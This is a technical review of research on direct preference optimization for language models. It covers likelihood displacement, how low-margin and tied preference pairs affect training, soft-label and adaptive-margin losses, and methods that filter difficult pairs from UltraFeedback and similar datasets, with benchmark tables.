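If squeezing is the main problem, easy pairs may do more harm than difficult ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues draw this conclusion for models that handle images as well as text in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*. They argue that the DPO weight does not shrink fast enough on responses that already have low probability under the model. When the implicit margin $m_{\text{im}}$ puts $\sigma(m_{\text{im}})$ between 0.8 and 0.99, the weight is still between 0.2 and 0.01, which they consider enough to distort training. Their method reduces the influence of these easy rejected responses and keeps that of the hard ones, roughly the reverse of filtering out difficult pairs. However, they call a rejected response easy when it has low probability under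 the current model, and a pair with a wide rating margin may not contain such a response.

The loss also favours lowering the rejected response's probability over raising the chosen one's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this to the logarithm. Cutting a rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the log-ratio gap by 0.69, whereas adding the same 0.01 to a chosen response at 0.20 widens it by only 0.05. The rejected term can therefore dominate training even when the two responses have nothing in common.

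Some loss of probability may even be unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises a later argument for this by Rafailov and co-authors. If the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. Any change to the model then lowers their average log-probability. The argument applies less directly to UltraFeedback, where the responses came from a pool of other models. Razin and colleagues showed with low-CHES subsets that chosen responses there can gain probability.

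*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, rather than to an even decline across the response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which an update on one pair also changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs. A chosen response may therefore lose probability because of another pair in the dataset, whatever the margin of its own pair.

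### Three bands of UltraFeedback

Pang and colleagues ran the most direct test of rating margins. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by rating margin, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Equal sample sizes make the comparison fair, but at their usual batch size of 128, one pass over 5,000 pairs is only about 39 updates.

Pairs with wide margins gave the best results on every measure. The training loss fell fastest on the band with the widest margins and slowest on the band with the narrowest. Reward accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward) and the average implicit margin followed the same order. Both the length-controlled and the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also declined from the widest band to the narrowest. Pang and colleagues plot these results without giving the values for each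 band.

They also trained on pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Both responses had high ratings in one set of 2,000 pairs and low ratings in another. The table compares the AlpacaEval 2 results with those of the models before DPO.

| Model | Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none (SFT start) | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | ties with high ratings | 2.68 | 6.34 |
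| Llama-3-8B | ties with low ratings | 2.88 | 7.58 |
| Mistral-7B | none (SFT start) | 2.39 | 1.24 |
| Mistral-7B | ties with high ratings | 4.20 | 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B | ties with low ratings | 3.27 | 1.93 |

Training on ties made Llama worse and Mistral better. Pang and colleagues conclude that high absolute quality helps slightly, but this holds only for Mistral; Llama did slightly better with the low-rated ties.

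Most of these differences are small. The standard error for the Llama starting model is about 1.0 point, and a second table in the paper lists that model at 3.43% and 9.57% instead of 3.73% and 10.19%, so the fall of about one point in Llama's length-controlled win rate could be noise. The 3.9-point fall in its raw win rate with the high-rated ties is harder to dismiss. The gains for Mistral are puzzling, because a tie doesn't indicate which response is better, and 2,000 pairs amount to only about 16 updates. They show at least that training on ties is not always harmful.

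### A small rating margin is not the same as similar text

Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results on low-margin pairs to likelihood displacement, and suggest that small differences between nearly identical responses make the gradient unstable. Their experiment shows slow learning on these pairs, but it does not measure displacement. The loss, the reward accuracy and the implicit margin all depend on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose training raises the chosen log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected one by 5 in one model, but lowers the chosen by 10 and the rejected by 20 in another. The gap is 10 in both cases, so all three measures are identical, but only the second model shows displacement. Distinguishing the two cases requires the chosen log-probability for each band, which Pang and colleagues do not report.

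Label noise is another, simpler explanation for slow learning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels on near-ties are nearly random, so a model trained on them has little consistent preference to learn. Its loss would fall slowly and its accuracy would stay low even if no chosen response lost probability.

The theory of displacement concerns responses that the model represents similarly, but two responses can earn the same rating without being similar. Among the ties that Pang and colleagues print, the two sentences with "infuse" are almost identical. In another tie, the prompt is "Hello! How have you been?" One response explains that an AI has no feelings and the other replies "I'm doing well, thank you for asking!", yet both are rated 7.0. The negative correlation between rating margin and embedding distance also does not support the idea that low-margin pairs are mostly near-copies,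 although embedding distance may not track displacement any better than edit distance does.

In some datasets, responses that are close in quality also have similar representations in the model. In Razin and colleagues' pairs of two refusals, the responses were tied on safety and the model represented them similarly. This overlap may be much smaller in open-ended data such as UltraFeedback.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used another definition of a low margin in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They removed the UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses differed by at most 3 in log-probability under the reference model. Across four Mistral and Llama models, this changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 0.33 points, raising it for two models and lowering it for two. If these pairs had been seriously disrupting training, DPO should have improved without them.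 Chen and colleagues conclude that the log-probability gap is an imperfect sign of an ambiguous pair. It is also a poor sign of similarity, since two unrelated texts can have the same total log-probability.

They then trained on 100 of the removed pairs with their own method, ComPO, which tries many small random changes to the model's output layer and combines them into an update, favouring those that make the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less so. For one pair in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one fell from −47.410 to −47.520. A different update rule can therefore move both probabilities in the intended directions for at least some low-margin pairs. Length-controlled win rates rose by 1.1 to 2.9 points compared with DPO trained without these pairs, although one Mistral model fell from 14.2% to 10.5% on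 Arena-Hard.

Pang and colleagues computed CHES scores for UltraFeedback to compare filtering methods, which gave them most of what they needed to check their explanation. However, they do not report whether pairs with small rating margins have higher CHES scores.

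## Softening the preference loss on uncertain pairs

A developer who doubts the labels on low-margin pairs can keep the pairs and soften the loss on them. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate label uncertainty. Some apply one estimate to the whole dataset, while others use ratings, the model's own margins or explicit tie labels.

### Hard labels and the margins they imply

A hard label treats the chosen response as better with probability 1. A soft label gives a lower probability, such as 0.55. To see what difference this makes, suppose that annotators prefer the first of two responses with probability $p$. Averaged over their labels, the DPO loss on the pair is

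$$-p\log\sigma(m_{\text{im}}) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m_{\text{im}}).$$

Its derivative with respect to the implicit reward margin is $\sigma(m_{\text{im}}) - p$, so the loss is lowest at

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Probability that the chosen response is better | Best implicit margin | Log-ratio gap at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 29.4 |
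| 1 (one hard label) | no finite value | no finite value |

When one response is preferred 55% of the time, a margin of 0.20 is enough to fit that preference, but a single hard label puts no limit on the margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this undermines the KL penalty. If a pair has only one label, the observed preference is 100% even when the true one is 80%, and the best model under DPO gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. In a toy problem with three possible responses, DPO moved all the probability to the response that won every comparison, at every penalty strength they tried.

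However, a language model cannot set each pair's margin separately, because all pairs share the same parameters. Conflicting labels on many similar near-ties therefore partly cancel, much as split votes on one pair would. Hard labels are noisy but unbiased if they are drawn at rates that match the true preference probabilities. They do the most harm once the model starts to memorise individual pairs, and training for a single epoch limits this memorisation.

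IPO's fixed target for the log-ratio gap $\Delta$ prevents unlimited growth:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5 for every pair. By the table above, that is too much for a 55% preference and far too little for a 95% one. IPO has not done well in the benchmark comparisons either. Gao and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% for IPO on Llama-3-8B, against 18.2% for DPO.

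### Label smoothing

Label noise occurs when the response marked as chosen is the worse one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models it as random flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$ for every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, wrong labels are most common in low-margin pairs.

Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Mitchell, applies the constant flip rate as label smoothing:

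$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m_{\text{im}}) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m_{\text{im}}).$$

The pair's gradient weight changes from $\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})$ to $\sigma(-m_{\text{im}}) - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.4 instead of 0.5 and reaches zero at a margin of 2.20. Above that margin, the weight is negative, so training narrows the margin. But the weight falls by the same 0.1 for every pair, so mislabelled pairs can keep large weights. At a margin of −2, for example, the weight only falls from 0.88 to 0.78.

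In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 preference pairs, then trained GPT-2 Large on the pairs to write positive film reviews. The mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO, compared with 0.99 for DPO on the original labels. In a dialogue task, DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 45.78% over the starting model, and conservative DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ improved it by 39.16%.

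Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the flipped term instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m_{\text{im}}) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. It raises every weight by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it widens margins more aggressively than DPO instead of softening the push. It reached 0.99 on the film reviews and 51.20% in dialogue. The film-review result is weak evidence about near-ties because the team had already removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, so the flips mostly put wrong labels on pairs with a real difference in quality.

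Gao and colleagues tested uniform smoothing on UltraFeedback, which has many near-ties, assuming that each label was correct with probability 0.6. The smoothing barely changed the results.

| Model | Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO with smoothing | 17.7 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
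| Mistral-7B | DPO with smoothing | 15.2 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

This smoothing was strong. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the loss for every pair is lowest at a margin of 0.41, almost exactly the threshold of 0.4 at which Gao and colleagues count a pair as learned. One likely reason for the small effect is that uniform smoothing does not change the relative weights of pairs at the start of training. All weights fall from 0.5 to 0.1, which shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, and an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels a change in gradient size. The result is evidence against treating all labels as equally doubtful, but it doesn't show what happens when the smoothing depends on the pair.

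### Soft targets from ratings

Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) makes the smoothing depend on the ratings. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the rating margin $M$ into a target probability $p = \sigma(cM)$, where $c$ is a scale that the developer chooses, and put it into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMPO}} = -\sigma(cM)\log\sigma(m_{\text{im}}) - \big(1-\sigma(cM)\big)\log\sigma(-m_{\text{im}}).$$

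The loss is lowest when the implicit margin equals $cM$, which is why the name refers to matching margins. With $c = 0.3$, roughly the scale in the paper's illustration, the spider pair, rated 9 and 2, gets a target probability of 0.89 and a target margin of 2.1. The email pair, rated 8 and 7.5, gets a target probability of 0.54 and a target margin of 0.15. The gradient weight is $p - \sigma(m_{\text{im}})$, so at the start of training it is 0.39 for the spider pair and 0.04 for the email pair. MMPO therefore comes close to filtering out near-ties early in training. An exact tie starts with a weight of zero, and training pulls its margin back whenever it moves away from zero.

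Kim and colleagues compared MMPO with DPO on UltraFeedback and on a 55,000-response sample of SHP, a dataset whose scores come from Reddit votes. The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Model | Dataset | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma-2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
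| Gemma-7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO's gains are small on UltraFeedback but much larger on SHP, where DPO left the 7B model worse than it had been before preference training. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, which would make the size of the margin more useful. MMPO also improved the 7B model's ability to tell better responses from worse ones, raising its RewardBench average from 73.0 to 75.6.

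*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels seemed to help reward models learn from the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, where margins alone added little. A reward model can supply the margins for preference training. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that distils a reward model into the language model, with results similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

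All these targets depend on calibration. A target of 0.54 is right only if annotators would prefer the chosen response about 54% of the time, and the ratings alone are not enough to check this. If $c$ were 2.2 instead of 0.3, the same half-point difference in the email pair would give a probability of 0.75 and a target margin of 1.1, about seven times as large. Kim and colleagues chose the scale by accuracy on validation pairs, which measures whether the model orders responses correctly but not whether its margins are the right size. They do report that MMPO models were better calibrated than DPO models. A more direct test would be to collect several independent judgements per pair and compare the share favouring the chosen response with $\sigma(cM)$.

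### Smaller target margins for ambiguous pairs

γ-PO needs no ratings at training time, since it estimates ambiguity from the model being trained. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, start from a loss with a target margin, as in SimPO, and give each pair its own target $\gamma_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma\text{-PO}} = -\log\sigma(m_i - \gamma_i),$$

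where $m_i$ is the pair's current implicit margin, computed with either DPO's reward or SimPO's. Before each update, the algorithm chooses the targets by minimising

$$\text{average of } \big[-\log\sigma(m_i-\gamma_i)\big] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{uniform}), \qquad q_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j},$$

while holding the average target at a base value $\gamma_0$. Raising a pair's target slightly increases its loss at a rate of $\sigma(\gamma_i - m_i)$, which is highest for pairs with small or negative margins. The cheapest allocation therefore takes some of the target away from those pairs and gives it to pairs that the model already separates well. The KL term keeps the targets from spreading too far apart.

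The method resembles label smoothing with a different $\varepsilon$ for each pair, as the gradient weights show. With the base target, the weight of a pair is $\sigma(\gamma_0 - m_i)$. Smoothing would reduce it by $\varepsilon$, while γ-PO changes it to $\sigma(\gamma_i - m_i)$. The two have the same effect when

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\gamma_0 - m_i) - \sigma(\gamma_i - m_i).$$

Suppose $\gamma_0 = 0.5$. For a near-tie with a margin of 0, lowering the target to 0.3 cuts the weight from 0.62 to 0.57, the same as smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For a clear pair with a margin of 2, raising the target to 0.7 lifts the weight from 0.18 to 0.21, the same as sharpening the label with $\varepsilon = -0.03$. Sun and colleagues state the connection as a theorem, but they equate the values of the two losses instead of their gradients, so their formula gives a negative $\varepsilon$, the opposite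 of smoothing, when the target falls for a correctly ordered pair.

The equivalence holds only at the pair's current margin. Fixed smoothing reduces the weight to zero once the margin is large enough, whereas the γ-PO weight stays positive at any finite margin, so γ-PO slows the growth of a near-tie's margin but sets no point at which it should stop. γ-PO also cannot distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled one that the model has not yet learned, because both have low implicit margins.

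To test the method, Sun and colleagues had each of four instruction-tuned models write five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. They scored the responses with ArmoRM and paired the best with the worst, which probably removed many near-ties before training. Their main comparison includes uniform smoothing, which they call rDPO, although their formula is the one for conservative DPO. The table shows the average of three scores: the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard.

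| Model | DPO | DPO, uniform smoothing | γ-PO with DPO | SimPO | SimPO, uniform smoothing | γ-PO with SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 44.2 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.0 |

γ-PO improved on the unsmoothed loss in all eight cases and added less than 1% to training time. Its advantage over uniform smoothing is smaller. With SimPO it was about two points on every model, but with DPO it ranged from nothing on Llama to 3.2 points on Gemma. Uniform smoothing also did better here than in Gao and colleagues' test, perhaps because Sun and colleagues tried only values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1.

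The Mistral result is hard to attribute to the adaptive targets, which vary only between about 0.23 and 0.28 in the paper's plot. A difference of 0.05 can change a pair's weight by little more than 0.01, yet the average score was 2.1 points higher than SimPO's. Sun and colleagues also list a base setting of 0.15 for this model, below the range of 0.3 to 1.0 that they list for SimPO's search. Part of the gain may come from that setting.

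### Comparing the strength of two preferences

Another way to avoid uncalibrated ratings is to ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. For example, an annotator could say that the better spider answer beats its rival by more than the better email subject line does. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, call this a preference over preferences. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's current implicit margin as the target for the stronger pair:

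$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}} = -\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

The gradient passes only through $m_{\text{strong}}$, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, the method also limits the target to a fixed range starting at zero and computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the model.

How much a near-tie contributes to training depends on which pairs are compared. If the developer draws pairs at random, near-ties are usually the weaker pair in a comparison and contribute few gradients. Chittepu and colleagues compared random drawing with a version in which every pair appears equally often as the stronger one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds and used the existing ratings to decide which pair was stronger.

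| Method | Accuracy on test pairs (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.15 | 11.74 ± 0.74 |
| DPO with the rating margin as target | 71.85 | 12.40 ± 0.71 |
| DPO-PoP, equal representation | 79.97 | 12.30 ± 0.70 |
| DPO-PoP, random comparisons | 71.09 | 14.24 ± 1.06 |

Equal representation made the model much better at ordering pairs with small rating margins, but the model wrote worse responses than the one trained on random comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences. The accuracy gain persisted when they replaced the comparison labels with random ones, so it did not depend on informative comparisons.

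They also had GPT-4.1 make the comparisons for 5,000 pairs. Excluding ties, it agreed with the order implied by the UltraFeedback ratings 75.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rating differences are therefore informative about preference strength, but the two LLM annotators still disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. DPO-PoP reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.07% with GPT-4.1's labels and 10.40% with the rating margin as target, against 7.66% for DPO. The margins of error are around one point, so using strength information clearly helped, but the new labels did not clearly beat the ratings.

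### Ties as a third outcome

A label can also record a near-tie as a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley-Terry model with older statistical models that allow three outcomes. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m_{\text{im}} - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m_{\text{im}}-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m_{\text{im}}-\alpha).$$

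Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, about 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, the chosen response wins with probability 0.71, ties with probability 0.25 and loses with probability 0.04. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded outcome. For a pair labelled as a win, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For a tie, it is lowest at a margin of zero, so training pulls the margin towards zero. They also tested the Davidson model, which treats ties in a similar way.

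In their translation experiment, BLOOMZ-mt-7b generated 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence in a test set, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them. For each sentence, the highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The team ran similar experiments on French-English translation and on summarisation.

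Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response marked as chosen, made the results worse on all three tasks. The tie-aware losses avoided this, and models trained with them on both clear and tied pairs roughly matched DPO models trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. Including the ties did not raise the best achievable quality, so a developer who cares only about quality would have lost little by discarding them.

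The benefit was clearer when the models had to recognise ties among new translations. The table gives results at $\beta = 0.1$ and reports each margin as a mean and standard deviation.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised (%) | Ties recognised (%) | Implicit margin on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1 | 33.1 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0 | 62.1 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
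| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5 | 71.7 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs strongly preferred one translation over another even when the two were nearly equal in quality. Removing near-ties from the training data therefore does not make a model indifferent between similar responses.

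## Filtering out difficult pairs

To filter a dataset, a developer ranks the preference pairs, discards those beyond a cut-off, and runs standard DPO on the rest. Unlike softening the loss, this doesn't require an estimate of how doubtful each label is. Pang and colleagues describe filtering as common practice and give two examples, Selective DPO and BeeS. Both methods discard at least half of UltraFeedback and still beat DPO on the full dataset, but their developers disagree about why the discarded pairs harm training.

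### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues use their six scoring models to sort the pairs by validation loss, then run DPO on the pairs with the lowest loss, from easy to difficult. For UltraFeedback, they keep the easiest 50%. Shuffling the kept pairs gives similar results, so most of the gain comes from discarding difficult pairs rather than from the order of training.

| Model | Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
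|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

These are large gains over DPO, but MT-Bench scores rose much less, from 7.7 to 8.0 for Llama and from 7.3 to 7.4 for Mistral. The raw win rates rose more than the length-controlled ones, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

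The comparison in the table is not fully controlled because the DPO scores come from the SimPO paper, while the team trained Selective DPO itself and tuned its learning rate. An earlier experiment in the team's paper is fairer because the team tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the filtered data, with three random seeds per setting. Filtering helped all four models on both UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, and on UltraFeedback the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. This experiment used the reward model ArmoRM as the judge, but its questions were the 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Since the team chose its 50% cut-off from these results, the AlpacaEval scores in the table may slightly overstate the method's benefit, a problem that does not affect the Arena-Hard scores.

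### Three tests of why difficult pairs hurt

Gao and colleagues believe that difficult pairs hurt performance because they exceed the model's capacity. To rule out simpler explanations, they trained Mistral-7B on Argilla-7k pairs sorted from easy to difficult, and tried to remove the decline in win rate that began when training reached the difficult pairs.

They tried three changes, none of which helped. They first flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, in case those labels were wrong. Next they filled part of every batch with randomly chosen pairs, in case the model was forgetting what it had learned from the easy ones. Finally they raised and lowered the learning rate.

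The flipping test shows only that most of the labels in the hardest group are probably not wrong. A large minority could still be wrong, and many others could be close to random. Flipping the whole group can help only if more than half the labels are wrong. If 30% are wrong, for example, flipping corrects those but makes the other 70% wrong. Flipping doesn't help with near-ties either, because their labels are as random after flipping as before.

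The paper's case studies suggest such a mixture. Around the 60th percentile of validation loss, the labels are correct and the tasks are hard for a 7B model, such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. At the highest losses, the paper describes the pairs as likely mislabelled, shifted in style, or conceptually complex. The three easiest pairs all have a rejected response in a giggling, childlike voice. In one of the three hardest, a similar voice appears in the *chosen* response, while the rejected one correctly answers "Yes." A model that has learned to avoid that voice will correctly rank this pair against its label. Flipping only the hardest few percent would have been a sharper test.

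On UltraFeedback, the team also tried a more selective correction, flipping labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral, much smaller gains than those from filtering. This is better evidence against mislabelling as the main cause, but this test also leaves out near-ties, which have no correct label to restore.

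The other two tests rule out forgetting and a badly chosen learning rate, but they cannot distinguish limited capacity from label noise, because noisy labels could do damage whatever the order of the training pairs and at any reasonable learning rate. Argilla-7k is also the cleaner of the two datasets. The decline was steeper on UltraFeedback, which Gao and colleagues connect with the mislabelled pairs that other researchers had found there.

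Labels on low-margin pairs can be very noisy. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. They sorted the pairs by the absolute size of the explicit reward margin and had GPT-4 compare each pair 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, compared with 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

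They then ran DPO on Llama-2-7B, filtering the data by absolute implicit reward margin. Training on the 60% of pairs with the largest margins gave a win rate of 73.6% against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with 66.8% for all the data and 62.2% for the best random subset. The 60% was the best of several proportions tried, which somewhat exaggerates the advantage. Still, filtering helped on a dataset that plainly contained noise, and that noise could explain the gain without assuming that the removed pairs were too difficult for the model.

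### Does a larger model benefit from more difficult pairs?

The strongest evidence for the capacity explanation comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k, sorted by validation loss, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the win rate against the percentage of data used. The peak was at 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

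If the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, one might expect every model to peak at about the same place. The pattern also fits the long-addition example, since a larger model is more likely to identify the correct sum. But larger models may be less affected by noisy labels, which would produce the same pattern. The peak of a fitted parabola is hard to locate when the curve is fairly flat, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. If the points are checkpoints from one pass through the sorted data, as in the paper's main experiment, a model trained on 81% of the data has also trained for longer than one trained on 64%, so a later peak could reflect slower learning.

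In a related experiment, the team trained a 7B model on data that a 3B model had ranked by difficulty. This helped, but slightly less than using the 7B model's own ranking. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the model, which must be true if the capacity explanation is correct.

### BeeS and parameter shrinkage

Deng and colleagues start from noise instead of capacity. They assume that the reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features, and that training has to learn the weights. Let $d > 0$ be the true difference in reward between two responses. The annotator sees this difference through some noise $\zeta$, so the better response wins with probability

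$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta\big[\sigma(d+\zeta)\big].$$

The logistic function flattens out as its input grows, so positive noise raises the probability less than an equal amount of negative noise lowers it. On average, the noise pulls the probability towards one half. Training on these weaker preferences shrinks the weights towards zero.

Suppose $d = 2$ and the noise is $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability. Without noise, the better response would win 88% of the time. With noise, it wins 98% of the time when the noise is $+2$ and 50% when it is $-2$, or 74% on average. A model that fits this average rate learns a difference of about 1.05, roughly half the true one.

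Selecting pairs with large observed margins has the opposite effect. In the example, keeping only pairs with observed margins above 3 leaves those where the noise was $+2$. The better response now wins 98% of the time, and the model learns a difference of 4. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and argue that it can offset the shrinkage. They add that training needs regularisation or early stopping, because the weights can grow without limit if the kept preferences are perfectly consistent.

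The argument explains why noisy data weakens what a model learns, but it doesn't show that the two effects cancel. Here the filter changes an estimate from half the true value to twice the true value. The argument also concerns the size of the learned differences more than their direction. If noise shrank them all by the same factor, a developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$, which widens the log-ratio gaps. The practical case for large margins depends more on a simpler point in the same analysis, that noise rarely reverses the labels on such pairs.

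### Combining two margins

Explicit and implicit reward margins correlate only weakly, so BeeS uses both. It first rescales each margin $m^i$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\min(\max(m^i, L), U) - L}{U - L}.$$

The lower bound $L$ is −2, and the upper bound $U$ is set so that only a few extreme pairs lie above it. BeeS treats $p_i$ as the probability that the label is correct according to source $i$. Assuming that the sources are independent given the true preference, it combines them as

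$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

and keeps the pairs with the highest $P$. The table works through four invented pairs with $U = 8$ for both sources. As in BeeS, the implicit margins leave out $\beta$.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | $p_{\text{ex}}$ | $p_{\text{im}}$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear on both | 5 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Near-tie on both | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
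| Mild conflict | 6 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Strong conflict | 6 | −3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The near-tie pair scores far below one half because the rescaling puts the neutral point at a margin of 3, halfway between the bounds. The scores are useful for ranking pairs but are not calibrated probabilities. A margin at or below −2 from one source rules a pair out unless the other source's margin is at its upper bound, in which case the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Conversely, if one margin reaches $U$, then $P = 1$ even when the other is −1.9, although the choice of $U$ makes such cases rare.

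### Near-zero margins against negative ones

Deng and colleagues also ran the most informative comparison of which pairs do harm. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on sets of 2,000 pairs, chosen by margin from UltraFeedback, HH (the same kind of dialogue data that Lin and colleagues used) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback (%) | HH (%) | TL;DR (%) |
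|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9 | 84.3 | 46.5 |
| Explicit margin: most positive | 91.2 | 82.3 | 66.3 |
| Explicit margin: near zero | 73.3 | 76.5 | 42.0 |
| Explicit margin: most negative | 25.8 | 69.8 | 22.0 |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 89.8 | 92.3 | 30.8 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 77.1 | 81.3 | 43.0 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 37.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| BeeS | 91.7 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
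| Full dataset | 81.0 | 92.0 | 36.8 |

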